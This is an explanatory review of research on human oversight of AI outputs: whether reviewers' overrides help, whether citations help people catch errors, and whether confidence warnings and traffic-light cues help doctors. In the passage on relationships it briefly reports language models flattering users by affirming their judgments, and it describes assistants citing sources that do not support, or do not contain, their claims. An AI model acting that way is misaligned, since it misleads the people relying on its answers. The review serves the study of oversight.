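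The four conditions concern what a reviewer can do, not whether she has fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and marks down people of colour whom the system had ranked highly. That reviewer could meet all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues also cite work suggesting that people in badly designed jobs sometimes change outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more motivating work would make good intentions more likely.

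### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

These accounts mostly describe one person and one system. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight is better understood through relationships among people. Drawing on studies of radiology, policing, financial trading and law, she describes expertise as something professionals create and maintain by dealing with one another. If an AI's confident answer makes a doctor less likely to ask a colleague, the doctor loses a second opinion now and some of the expertise she would need to challenge the AI later. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did on average, and users preferred models that did so.

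Her argument fits the four conditions well. A colleague who hasn't consulted the same AI can supply independent grounds, and a developer can tell a reviewer where the system tends to fail. The person affected by the decision often has the contrary evidence. In the PreA trial, for instance, specialists could check the chatbot's report with the patient. Redesigning the screen would not have helped Safahi's payment reviewers, because their problem was their managers. But Banks offers a theory without testing it, so it is unclear how many more errors reviewers would catch if they talked to one another more.

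### When rejecting an output makes things worse

Even if a reviewer meets all four conditions, whether a rejection helps depends on what replaces the rejected output. Reviewers A and B each saw 200 outputs, 20 of them wrong. Reviewer A rejected 12 wrong outputs and 18 right ones, and Reviewer B rejected 4 wrong outputs and 2 right ones.

A reliable recheck of every rejected output corrects the wrong ones and restores the right ones. If the reviewer's own answer replaces the AI's instead, and is right where the AI was wrong but wrong where the AI was right, reviewer A corrects 12 errors and creates 18, while reviewer B corrects four and creates two.

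| What replaces a rejected output | Errors left by A | Errors left by B | Errors left by the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable recheck | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| The reviewer's own answer | 26 | 18 | 20 |

The second assumption is exactly true of any question with two possible answers, one of them right. Overriding "cancer" means answering "no cancer", so whoever overrides a right output must be wrong. Overriding works less well on questions with more possible answers, because the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another. That happened in about a quarter of the cases in which Shaw and Nave's participants overrode a wrong answer. At that rate, A would leave about 29 errors and B about 19.

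With two possible answers, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the rejected outputs are wrong. This was true of four of B's six rejections but only 12 of A's 30. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, and H and F are again the shares of wrong and right outputs that a reviewer rejects, overriding helps only if

$$pH > (1-p)F$$

Reviewer A rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, so A improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. For Reviewer B, the threshold is about 5%. The AI in the example is wrong 10% of the time, so B helps and A does harm. If the AI were wrong only 4% of the time and the reviewers' rejection rates stayed the same, both would do harm.

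This calculation weights all errors equally, but an organisation may care much more about some than others. Suppose all 200 outputs are scans that the AI has cleared, but 20 of the patients are ill. Overriding the AI means sending the patient for a further test. Reviewer A sends 30 people, 12 of them ill, and misses eight ill patients. Reviewer B sends six people, four of them ill, and misses 16. A is the better reviewer if missing an ill patient is more than twice as bad as testing a healthy one, which it usually is. A also does better than the AI alone if missing an ill patient is more than one and a half times as bad as testing a healthy one.

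A sends 24 more outputs for rechecking than B and gets eight more errors corrected, or one for every three extra rechecks. An organisation with a reliable recheck should therefore prefer A if correcting one error is worth more than three rechecks. It should be much more careful about letting A write the replacement answers.

### How good are people's overrides?

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five experiments on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even though it outperforms people. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, on questions such as how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person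 who made the same mistake.

Shaw and Nave found that rewards and feedback made people better at rejecting an AI's wrong answers, but those answers were to puzzles, which a suspicious person can work out for themselves. Nobody can check a forecast of how a particular student will do that way, so a forecaster who has learned that the model is sometimes wrong still can't tell which forecasts to reject.

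The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few used anything like a current language model. The pattern still matches the calculation above, because the better the AI is, the larger the share of a person's overrides that reject correct answers.

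In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied real overrides by American bail judges, who saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release a defendant and could depart from it. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to highly salient events. The figures are estimates because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

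*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants had either added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well or repaid more. Some professionals chose without help. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had.

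The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. When the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. However, the researchers trained the AIs on data from the same pool of applicants, which may have inflated the advantage of always following the AI.

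The AIs still influenced the choices. Professionals without an AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. A group of reviewers can thus reject much of an AI's advice and still take on its bias. Always following the generic AI would have earned most professionals more money but also led to more discrimination, so "better" can mean earning more or discriminating less. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

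*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers that tested whether people respond differently to a mistake because it comes from an AI. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI. An on-screen list marked each of the five parts of the student's answer as right or wrong, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. For half of them the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for the others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

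Teachers who saw the harsh grade of 5 gave a new grade that was on average 1.38 points from the fair one when the 5 was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points when it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap between the two groups at 0.30 points, which is the basis for their headline figure of 22%. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The label made no detectable difference with the lenient grade, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

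This is good evidence that an AI label can make experts correct an error less, at least when the error is harsh. The reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, yet the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The effect is also small compared with how much of the error both groups left uncorrected. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have put a teacher three points from the fair grade, and on average both groups removed only about half of that error, even though it was plain from the list in front of them.

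### Leaving the decision to the AI

If most people's overrides make results worse, an organisation could stop them from overriding. Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have done better to accept every recommendation from an AI that was 85% accurate. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often bring in AI to avoid human mistakes and then put the same humans in charge of correcting it. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) argues for using human overseers only where they have proved effective at preventing harm. Foss also accepts that AI may handle some decisions better. The case for removing the power to override is strongest for routine decisions whose results soon become known, because an organisation can then check whether its reviewers' overrides improve those results.

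One reply is that some people's overrides help even when the average override does not. The best tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm, so removing everyone's power to override would lose those improvements. An organisation that tracked results could let the reviewers who improve on the algorithm override it, and send the others' objections to a recheck.

Experiments may also underrate what people can add, because the person and the AI usually see the same file. In practice, a reviewer often knows something the AI doesn't. Several of the Greek teachers raised this point, and one asked how an AI could know that a student had missed lessons through illness. Extra information doesn't always help, since most of the judges had more of it than their algorithm did and still overrode it badly. There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. The generic AI predicted applicants'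 performance well partly by using their gender and nationality, which an employer may have good reason to forbid.

The evidence on whether people can override an algorithm's bad advice is mixed. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece, mentions child welfare experts who corrected such advice, but also an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Like Walter, the piece favours testing whether oversight works instead of assuming it does.

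Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, that answer is accepted automatically. If it has several, a person picks one. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose freely, because they couldn't pick an answer there was good reason to exclude. But at 95%, about one set in twenty leaves out the right answer, and the person then can't choose it. A button that rejects the whole set and sends the case for a recheck would let the person object without replacing the AI's answer with her own. It would not help when the set has only one answer, because nobody looks at those cases.

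## Does showing sources help people catch errors?

Links to real, relevant sources help people reject wrong answers, but only a little. Many people never open the links, and most of those who do still accept the wrong answer. Citations also make people trust an answer more, even when the links are broken or irrelevant.

A provenance display is anything on screen that shows where a claim came from. It may be a list of links below the answer, a numbered citation after each sentence, a passage quoted beside the claim, or the date the AI retrieved the page. With any of these, someone still has to open the source to check the claim, find the relevant passage, compare the two, and judge whether the source is sound and up to date.

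Suppose the AI that told the woman she had sixty days to return her boots had linked to the shop's returns policy. She could have opened the link and seen that the limit was thirty. But if the link led to last year's policy, which did allow sixty days, the page would have supported the AI's answer. She would have caught the error only by asking how old the page was. A retrieval date would not have helped much, because the AI could have retrieved the outdated page that same day.

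### A real citation that does not support its sentence

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in May and June 2025, and their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers. The German broadcaster ARD asked "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" with an instruction to use ARD's own reporting where possible. Perplexity replied that Tagesschau, ARD's news programme, describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but it cited a Tagesschau source that contains no such description.

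Many readers would see the name Tagesschau and not open the link. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that people trust AI answers only as much as the news brands they cite, and Tagesschau is well known. A reader who does open the link has to read the whole page to confirm that the statement isn't there, which takes longer than finding a supporting passage and stopping. If the page quotes one of Orbán's critics, she also has to notice that the words are not Tagesschau's own. Even then, she knows only that the citation fails. The claim could still be true, because Tagesschau may have used those words elsewhere.

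Other answers in the study had different sourcing problems. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, and some real pages were behind paywalls. In an answer to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them in the text. Gemini used an eBay listing as a source on Chinese exports. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact, so even a reader who found the passage could have been misled. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle use the term "ceremonial citations" for references that only create an impression of research.

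The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. This figure includes answers with no sources at all, so it doesn't measure how often citations fail. Gemini accounts for much of the total: 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, and 42% had no direct link to any source. The rate was 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, or about 18% for the three together. Instructing the assistants to use a particular broadcaster may have caused some of the false attributions.

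AI assistants have changed a lot since mid-2025, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates. The assistants were already improving then. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in an earlier round.

### Good sources and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what happens when an AI gives good sources for an answer that may be wrong. They gave each of 308 American adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers. A fictitious AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with a paragraph of explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources, all real and relevant.

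| What Theta showed | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

With sources, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. When there was no explanation, sources raised d′, a measure of this ability, from about −0.33 to 0.15. It started below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so people were more suspicious of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Explanations without sources mainly made people less willing to reject any answer, right or wrong.

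The benefit was small in absolute terms. People who saw sources but no explanation were right about 53% of the time overall, barely better than chance. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the two rows with an explanation are the more realistic comparison. In those rows, sources reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by only about six percentage points.

If people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, showing sources without explanations would improve their overall accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with explanations and sources and 69% with sources alone, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

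Explanations occasionally revealed that an answer was wrong. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so people may have accepted fewer wrong answers there because those three questions were easier.

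Participants opened at least one source for about 26% of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of this gap may come from differences between people who open sources and people who don't. Getting people to open sources is only part of the problem, because they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after doing so. The study does not show whether they failed to find the relevant passage or found it and misunderstood it.

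People also took longer when they opened a source, averaging 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't. An extra minute is not much for a question about medicine, but it nearly doubles the time spent, which matters when someone asked the question to save time.

### How often people open sources in daily life

People seem to open sources much less often outside experiments. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. On pages where Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources, so checking one fully would often have meant opening at least three pages.

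The 1% figure is approximate because Pew looked for clicks on only the first three links in each summary and repeated the searches some weeks later to find out which ones produced a summary. Many searches also need no checking, because the answer is trivial or the person already partly knows it. Still, the rate of source clicking was much higher, at about 64%, in a laboratory study where Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT.

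People report checking sources much more often than Pew observed. In the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, a third said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. If a third of people consistently clicked through, Pew should have found a rate many times higher than 1%, even allowing for differences between countries.

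Newer surveys also rely on what people say they do. According to the journalism network GIJN, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 found that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news source. PPC Land's *News sites are dying* gives the figure as 4%, apparently because it counts all respondents. About 10% of people get news from chatbots in a given week, and 42% of that 10% is about 4%. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response.

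Google has recently begun to give website owners click data for its AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reports that on ten sites the click-through rate from these answers was less than half the rate from ordinary search results. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, reports that other site owners have seen equal or better rates. These figures measure traffic to particular sites, not how many readers checked an answer. But PPC Land reports that chatbot users who click through mainly want to verify information or learn more about the publication, so readers who don't click have often not checked the answer.

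In a nine-country survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 75% of people who ask AI factual questions said they trusted the answers, so most may not feel much need to check them.

### Trust in citations that nobody reads

A citation can affect people who never open it, because its presence suggests that the answer has support. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this by having 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

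People trusted answers more when they included citations. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one. The chatbot hadn't used the relevant pages to write its answer. The researchers' software found them afterward by searching Google for pages that matched the answer, so they might still have supported it.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. The study counted hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address as checking, so this is an upper limit on how many they checked properly. People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The researchers did not assign anyone to check, so the experiment can't show which explanation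 is right.

In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some people saw reference links with the answers and others didn't. Links increased people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or made up.

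However, the increase was statistically clear for only three of the nine subjects when each was analyzed separately: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs. Links also led people to click more and spend more time on the answers, but this added scrutiny wasn't enough to make them trust the bad links less.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether the quality of a citation matters. One possible reason is that a random link can look wrong from its address alone, such as a recipe link in answer to a question about the moon, while an invented reference on the right subject looks fine until someone tries to open it.

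Neither experiment measured whether people accepted wrong answers. Trusting a correct answer more because of a fake link does a person no immediate harm. Kim and colleagues did use wrong answers, but all of their sources were good. None of the three teams deliberately paired a wrong claim with a real source that doesn't support it, as in the Orbán problem. The results suggest that sources would help less in that case and might even do harm, since most readers would see the citation without discovering that it doesn't support the claim.

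### More research, more confidence in a wrong answer

People might catch more errors if they researched an answer properly. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 British freelancers and 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and updated their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

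Participants each spent around 16 hours on research. Afterward, they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research was of some use. But they chose the right answer about 74% of the time, and they could have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model.

It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search finds nothing against it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a search exposes 40% of its errors. The remaining answers are then right about 83% of the time. But confidence in the exposed answers should drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. The freelancers' average rose instead. They may have read too much into finding no contradiction, or into finding support for only part of an answer. They may also have trusted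 the model too little before they began.

The participants' written comments fit the first explanation. One participant reasoned that the AI must be correct because nothing specifically disputed its answer. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence for a non-expert with 20 minutes and a question about surgery, because she might not recognise one if she saw it.

Half of the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them evaluate its answer, but these did not improve accuracy. Where the model's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following an AI's suggestions about what to check leaves a reader in much the same position as checking only what the AI put in its summary.

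In a smaller, preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed hard questions with an older model that scored 75% on its own. People scored 69% after an ordinary conversation with it and 73% if they also saw arguments for both possible answers. Seeing arguments for the other answer may have helped, but people still scored lower than the model alone.

In these experiments, non-experts did open research on very hard questions rather than checking displayed sources. Someone checking a returns policy against a link should do far better. But the results suggest that telling people to "do their own research" is a poor safeguard when they lack the knowledge to interpret what they find.

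### Which displays make checking cheaper

A display makes checking cheaper only if it removes some of the reader's work:

| Display | Work left for the reader |
|---|---|
| List of links | Match links to claims, open them, find the passage, compare it, judge the source |
| Citation on each sentence | Open the link, find the passage, compare it, judge the source |
| Link to a highlighted passage | Open the link, compare the passage, judge the source |
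| Quoted passage beside the claim | Compare the passage, judge the source |
| Date of retrieval | All of the above, though the date can reveal that a source may be out of date |

A long list of links mostly makes an answer look well researched and reliable, but each extra link adds to the work of checking. A citation on each sentence is better, because the reader at least knows which page to open. Quoting the passage saves the most time, which should lead people to check more often if they weigh the effort against the benefit. Requiring a quotation would have helped with the Orbán answer, because the AI had no words from Tagesschau to quote.

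That argument is based only on the steps involved, since none of the experiments above tested quoted passages. Kim and colleagues list the position of sources and the amount of preview among the designs researchers still need to study. They also suggest placing sources above the explanation, because people in their experiment opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation to read. This difference could be due to chance.

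Quoted passages also have weaknesses. The software has to copy them directly from the source, because a language model that writes out a quotation may change it. In its answer about Musk, Gemini altered the wording of the radio segment it quoted. An exact quotation can also mislead if it comes from a satire or an outdated policy, and it doesn't show what the AI left out, such as the clause on worn shoes. Readers who don't compare the quotation with the claim may also see it as a stronger sign of reliability than a link.

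Researchers could test this by showing people true and false claims, each with a passage on the same subject that either supports the claim or doesn't. If quoted passages make checking easier, people should reject more of the unsupported claims than they do with links alone. If passages only make claims look reliable, people will accept more claims of every kind.

Sources can help even people who never check them, if they appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants said they had rejected answers that lacked sources for that reason. But whether an answer had sources was no guide to its accuracy, because the researchers attached them to right and wrong answers equally often. It would be a better guide if an AI system showed a citation only after a reliable check that the source supports the claim.

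## Do warnings of doubt and contradiction help?

Warnings that an AI's output may be wrong can help people catch errors, but results so far are mixed. In a 2026 trial, doctors reasoned better about patients when each of the AI's recommendations came with a traffic-light rating. In several other experiments, warnings changed how people used or rated an AI's answers without making people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Where errors are rare, even a good warning system gives mostly false alarms.

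A citation gives readers a place to check an answer, but they have to find any problem themselves. A warning can help them find it. It may express general doubt, or it may be a contradiction flag, which marks a conflict between an output and a source, another model's answer or another part of the same output. People sometimes notice such conflicts unaided, as some participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' study seem to have done when an explanation contradicted the answer above it. A flag could also alert readers who were not looking for conflicts.

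### How software produces a warning

The simplest way to warn of doubt is to have the model state how sure it is, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This statement is just more text from the same model, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

Software can also use the probabilities that a model calculates as it writes. A model builds each word from one or more fragments, and each fragment has a probability. Villavicencio and colleagues turned these into a doubt score for each word:

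$$\text{doubt} = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

Here n is the number of fragments in the word and p_i is the probability of each one. A word made of three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a score of about 0.29. The interface can colour the words with high scores. But the score measures uncertainty about the choice of word, not whether the claim is true. A model may split probability between "sixty" and "60", which mean the same thing, or assign a probability near 1 to a wrong "sixty" because it was trained on an outdated page.

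Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If seven replies give the woman sixty days to return her boots and three give thirty, the software reports a disagreement. It reports nothing when the model makes the same mistake all ten times. Comparing models from different companies reduces this problem, but different models can make the same mistake.

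Software can find conflicts between an output and a source by splitting the output into claims and using a model to judge whether the source supports each one. This would catch the sixty-day error if the source was the shop's current policy, but not if it was last year's. To catch an omission, such as the missing clause about worn shoes, the software would have to check whether each clause in the terms appears in the summary.

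A second AI can also critique the output. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by another model. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also made some up. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The models are now old, but the problem of invented criticisms is still relevant. A programmer can often check a criticism by running the code, but a patient reading a critique of a medical summary usually has no such test.

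### Doubt in words and percentages

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effect of expressing doubt in words by giving 404 people medical questions, in most cases with answers from a fictitious AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal expressions of uncertainty worked less well.

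Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

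Both studies used models that are now out of date, and current models may express doubt more or less accurately. But the wording could help people in the second study only because it carried information about which answers were right. A later experiment tested wording that carried no such information.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%). The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, attached both confidence levels to both right and wrong answers.

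People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers received the same two averages, 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence indicator had no connection to whether an answer was right, yet it affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither affected them much. Low confidence was a weak warning, since answers marked with it were still rated well above the midpoint on average. The experiment measured first impressions of a screenshot, so it doesn't show whether people would have acted on the answers.

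One reason may be that people disagree about what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues heard it described as the chance that an answer is right, the share of the answer that is accurate, and how closely the answer matches its source. One woman took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even an accurate confidence percentage could therefore lead people to check too little.

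After the ratings, the researchers revealed whether each answer was right. Trust fell most when people learned that a confident answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of low confidence, because following bad advice usually does more harm than ignoring good advice. However, if a system labels too many correct answers as uncertain, people have a reason to ignore those labels.

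### Highlighted words and steps

A single confidence rating doesn't help the reader find the doubtful part of a long answer. In research first published in 2023, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to compare cars using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong facts. Colouring the facts according to the model's confidence helped people spot the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting also reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. At least part of the effect, then, was that people became more suspicious in general.

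The newer experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues is less encouraging. They gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers alone. The others also saw one of three warnings: a doubt score for the whole answer, a doubt score for each step in a diagram of the argument, or red shading on doubtful words. Everyone had links and a search panel on the same screen.

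| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt score | 51.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 55.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 51.9% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Doubtful words shaded | 57.3% | 88.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. The shaded words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and people accepted more correct and more incorrect answers. Their threshold for rejecting an answer rose, but their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones hardly changed (d′ was about 0.9 without the shading and 1.0 with it). Perhaps people treated the unshaded words as safe, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

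The step-by-step scores had a different drawback. People who saw them clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They seem to have judged the answer from the diagram instead of looking elsewhere, and they were no more accurate than the group without scores.

Highlighting might still work despite these results. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's scores unchanged, even where it was confident and wrong, and better scores might have helped more. They also calculated the word scores from probabilities but had the model state the other scores itself, so the displays differed in the information they gave as well as in their level of detail.

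### A traffic light for doctors

The best evidence for warnings comes from the team that earlier found ChatGPT's flawed recommendations could mislead trained doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors who had also had training in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six.

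They randomly assigned some of the doctors to see the recommendations alone and the others to see them with two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded doctors that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating was the average confidence of three models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

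| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 90%. Confidence ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% average about 83%, so one low rating can turn the light red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 85% average about 92% and turn it orange. A green light requires a confidence rating of 100% from all three models, so many sound recommendations could come with an orange light.

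Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Under the scheme reproduced by Syfrah (2026), a doctor earned 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis or 9 for a reasonable one. Doctors also earned one point for each plausible alternative, one for each correct finding for or against a diagnosis, and up to three in total for suggested next steps.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is good evidence that the cues helped, although the true benefit could be small. If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. But orange and green lights may also have encouraged doctors to use sound advice, or false alarms may have discouraged some from using it, and the overall average doesn't separate these effects.

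The trial also did not test the two cues separately. The reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy may have made doctors warier of every recommendation, or the traffic light may have produced the whole effect by directing their attention to the bad ones. Two more groups, each given only one cue, could have separated the effects.

The light might also work less well on a model's natural mistakes. The three models rated recommendations containing errors that researchers had inserted, not mistakes of their own. If ChatGPT-5.1 had made a genuine error, GPT-5.1 might well have rated it as correct, and the other two models might have agreed.

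### When errors are rare

Half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed. When errors are that common, most warnings are justified, but an equally good warning system gives mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that a flag catches 80% of wrong outputs and also marks 10% of right ones. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.1(1-p)}$$

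For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| Outputs that are wrong | Flags | Correct flags | Errors without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 400 (89%) | 100 of 550 outputs (18%) |
| 5% | 135 | 40 (30%) | 10 of 865 outputs (1.2%) |
| 1% | 107 | 8 (7%) | 2 of 893 outputs (0.2%) |

With these rates, most flags are correct only if more than about 11% of outputs are wrong. As the AI becomes more accurate, each flag is therefore less likely to be correct, even if the warning system works as well as before.

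A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth following. For the bookkeeper who uses an AI to fill in forms, a wrong form costs £400, while a check costs £8 and finds 60% of errors. If 1% of the forms are wrong, checking them all isn't worth the cost. But a flagged form has a 7% chance of being wrong, so an £8 check saves about £18 on average. Checking all 107 flagged forms would cost £856 and save about £1,920.

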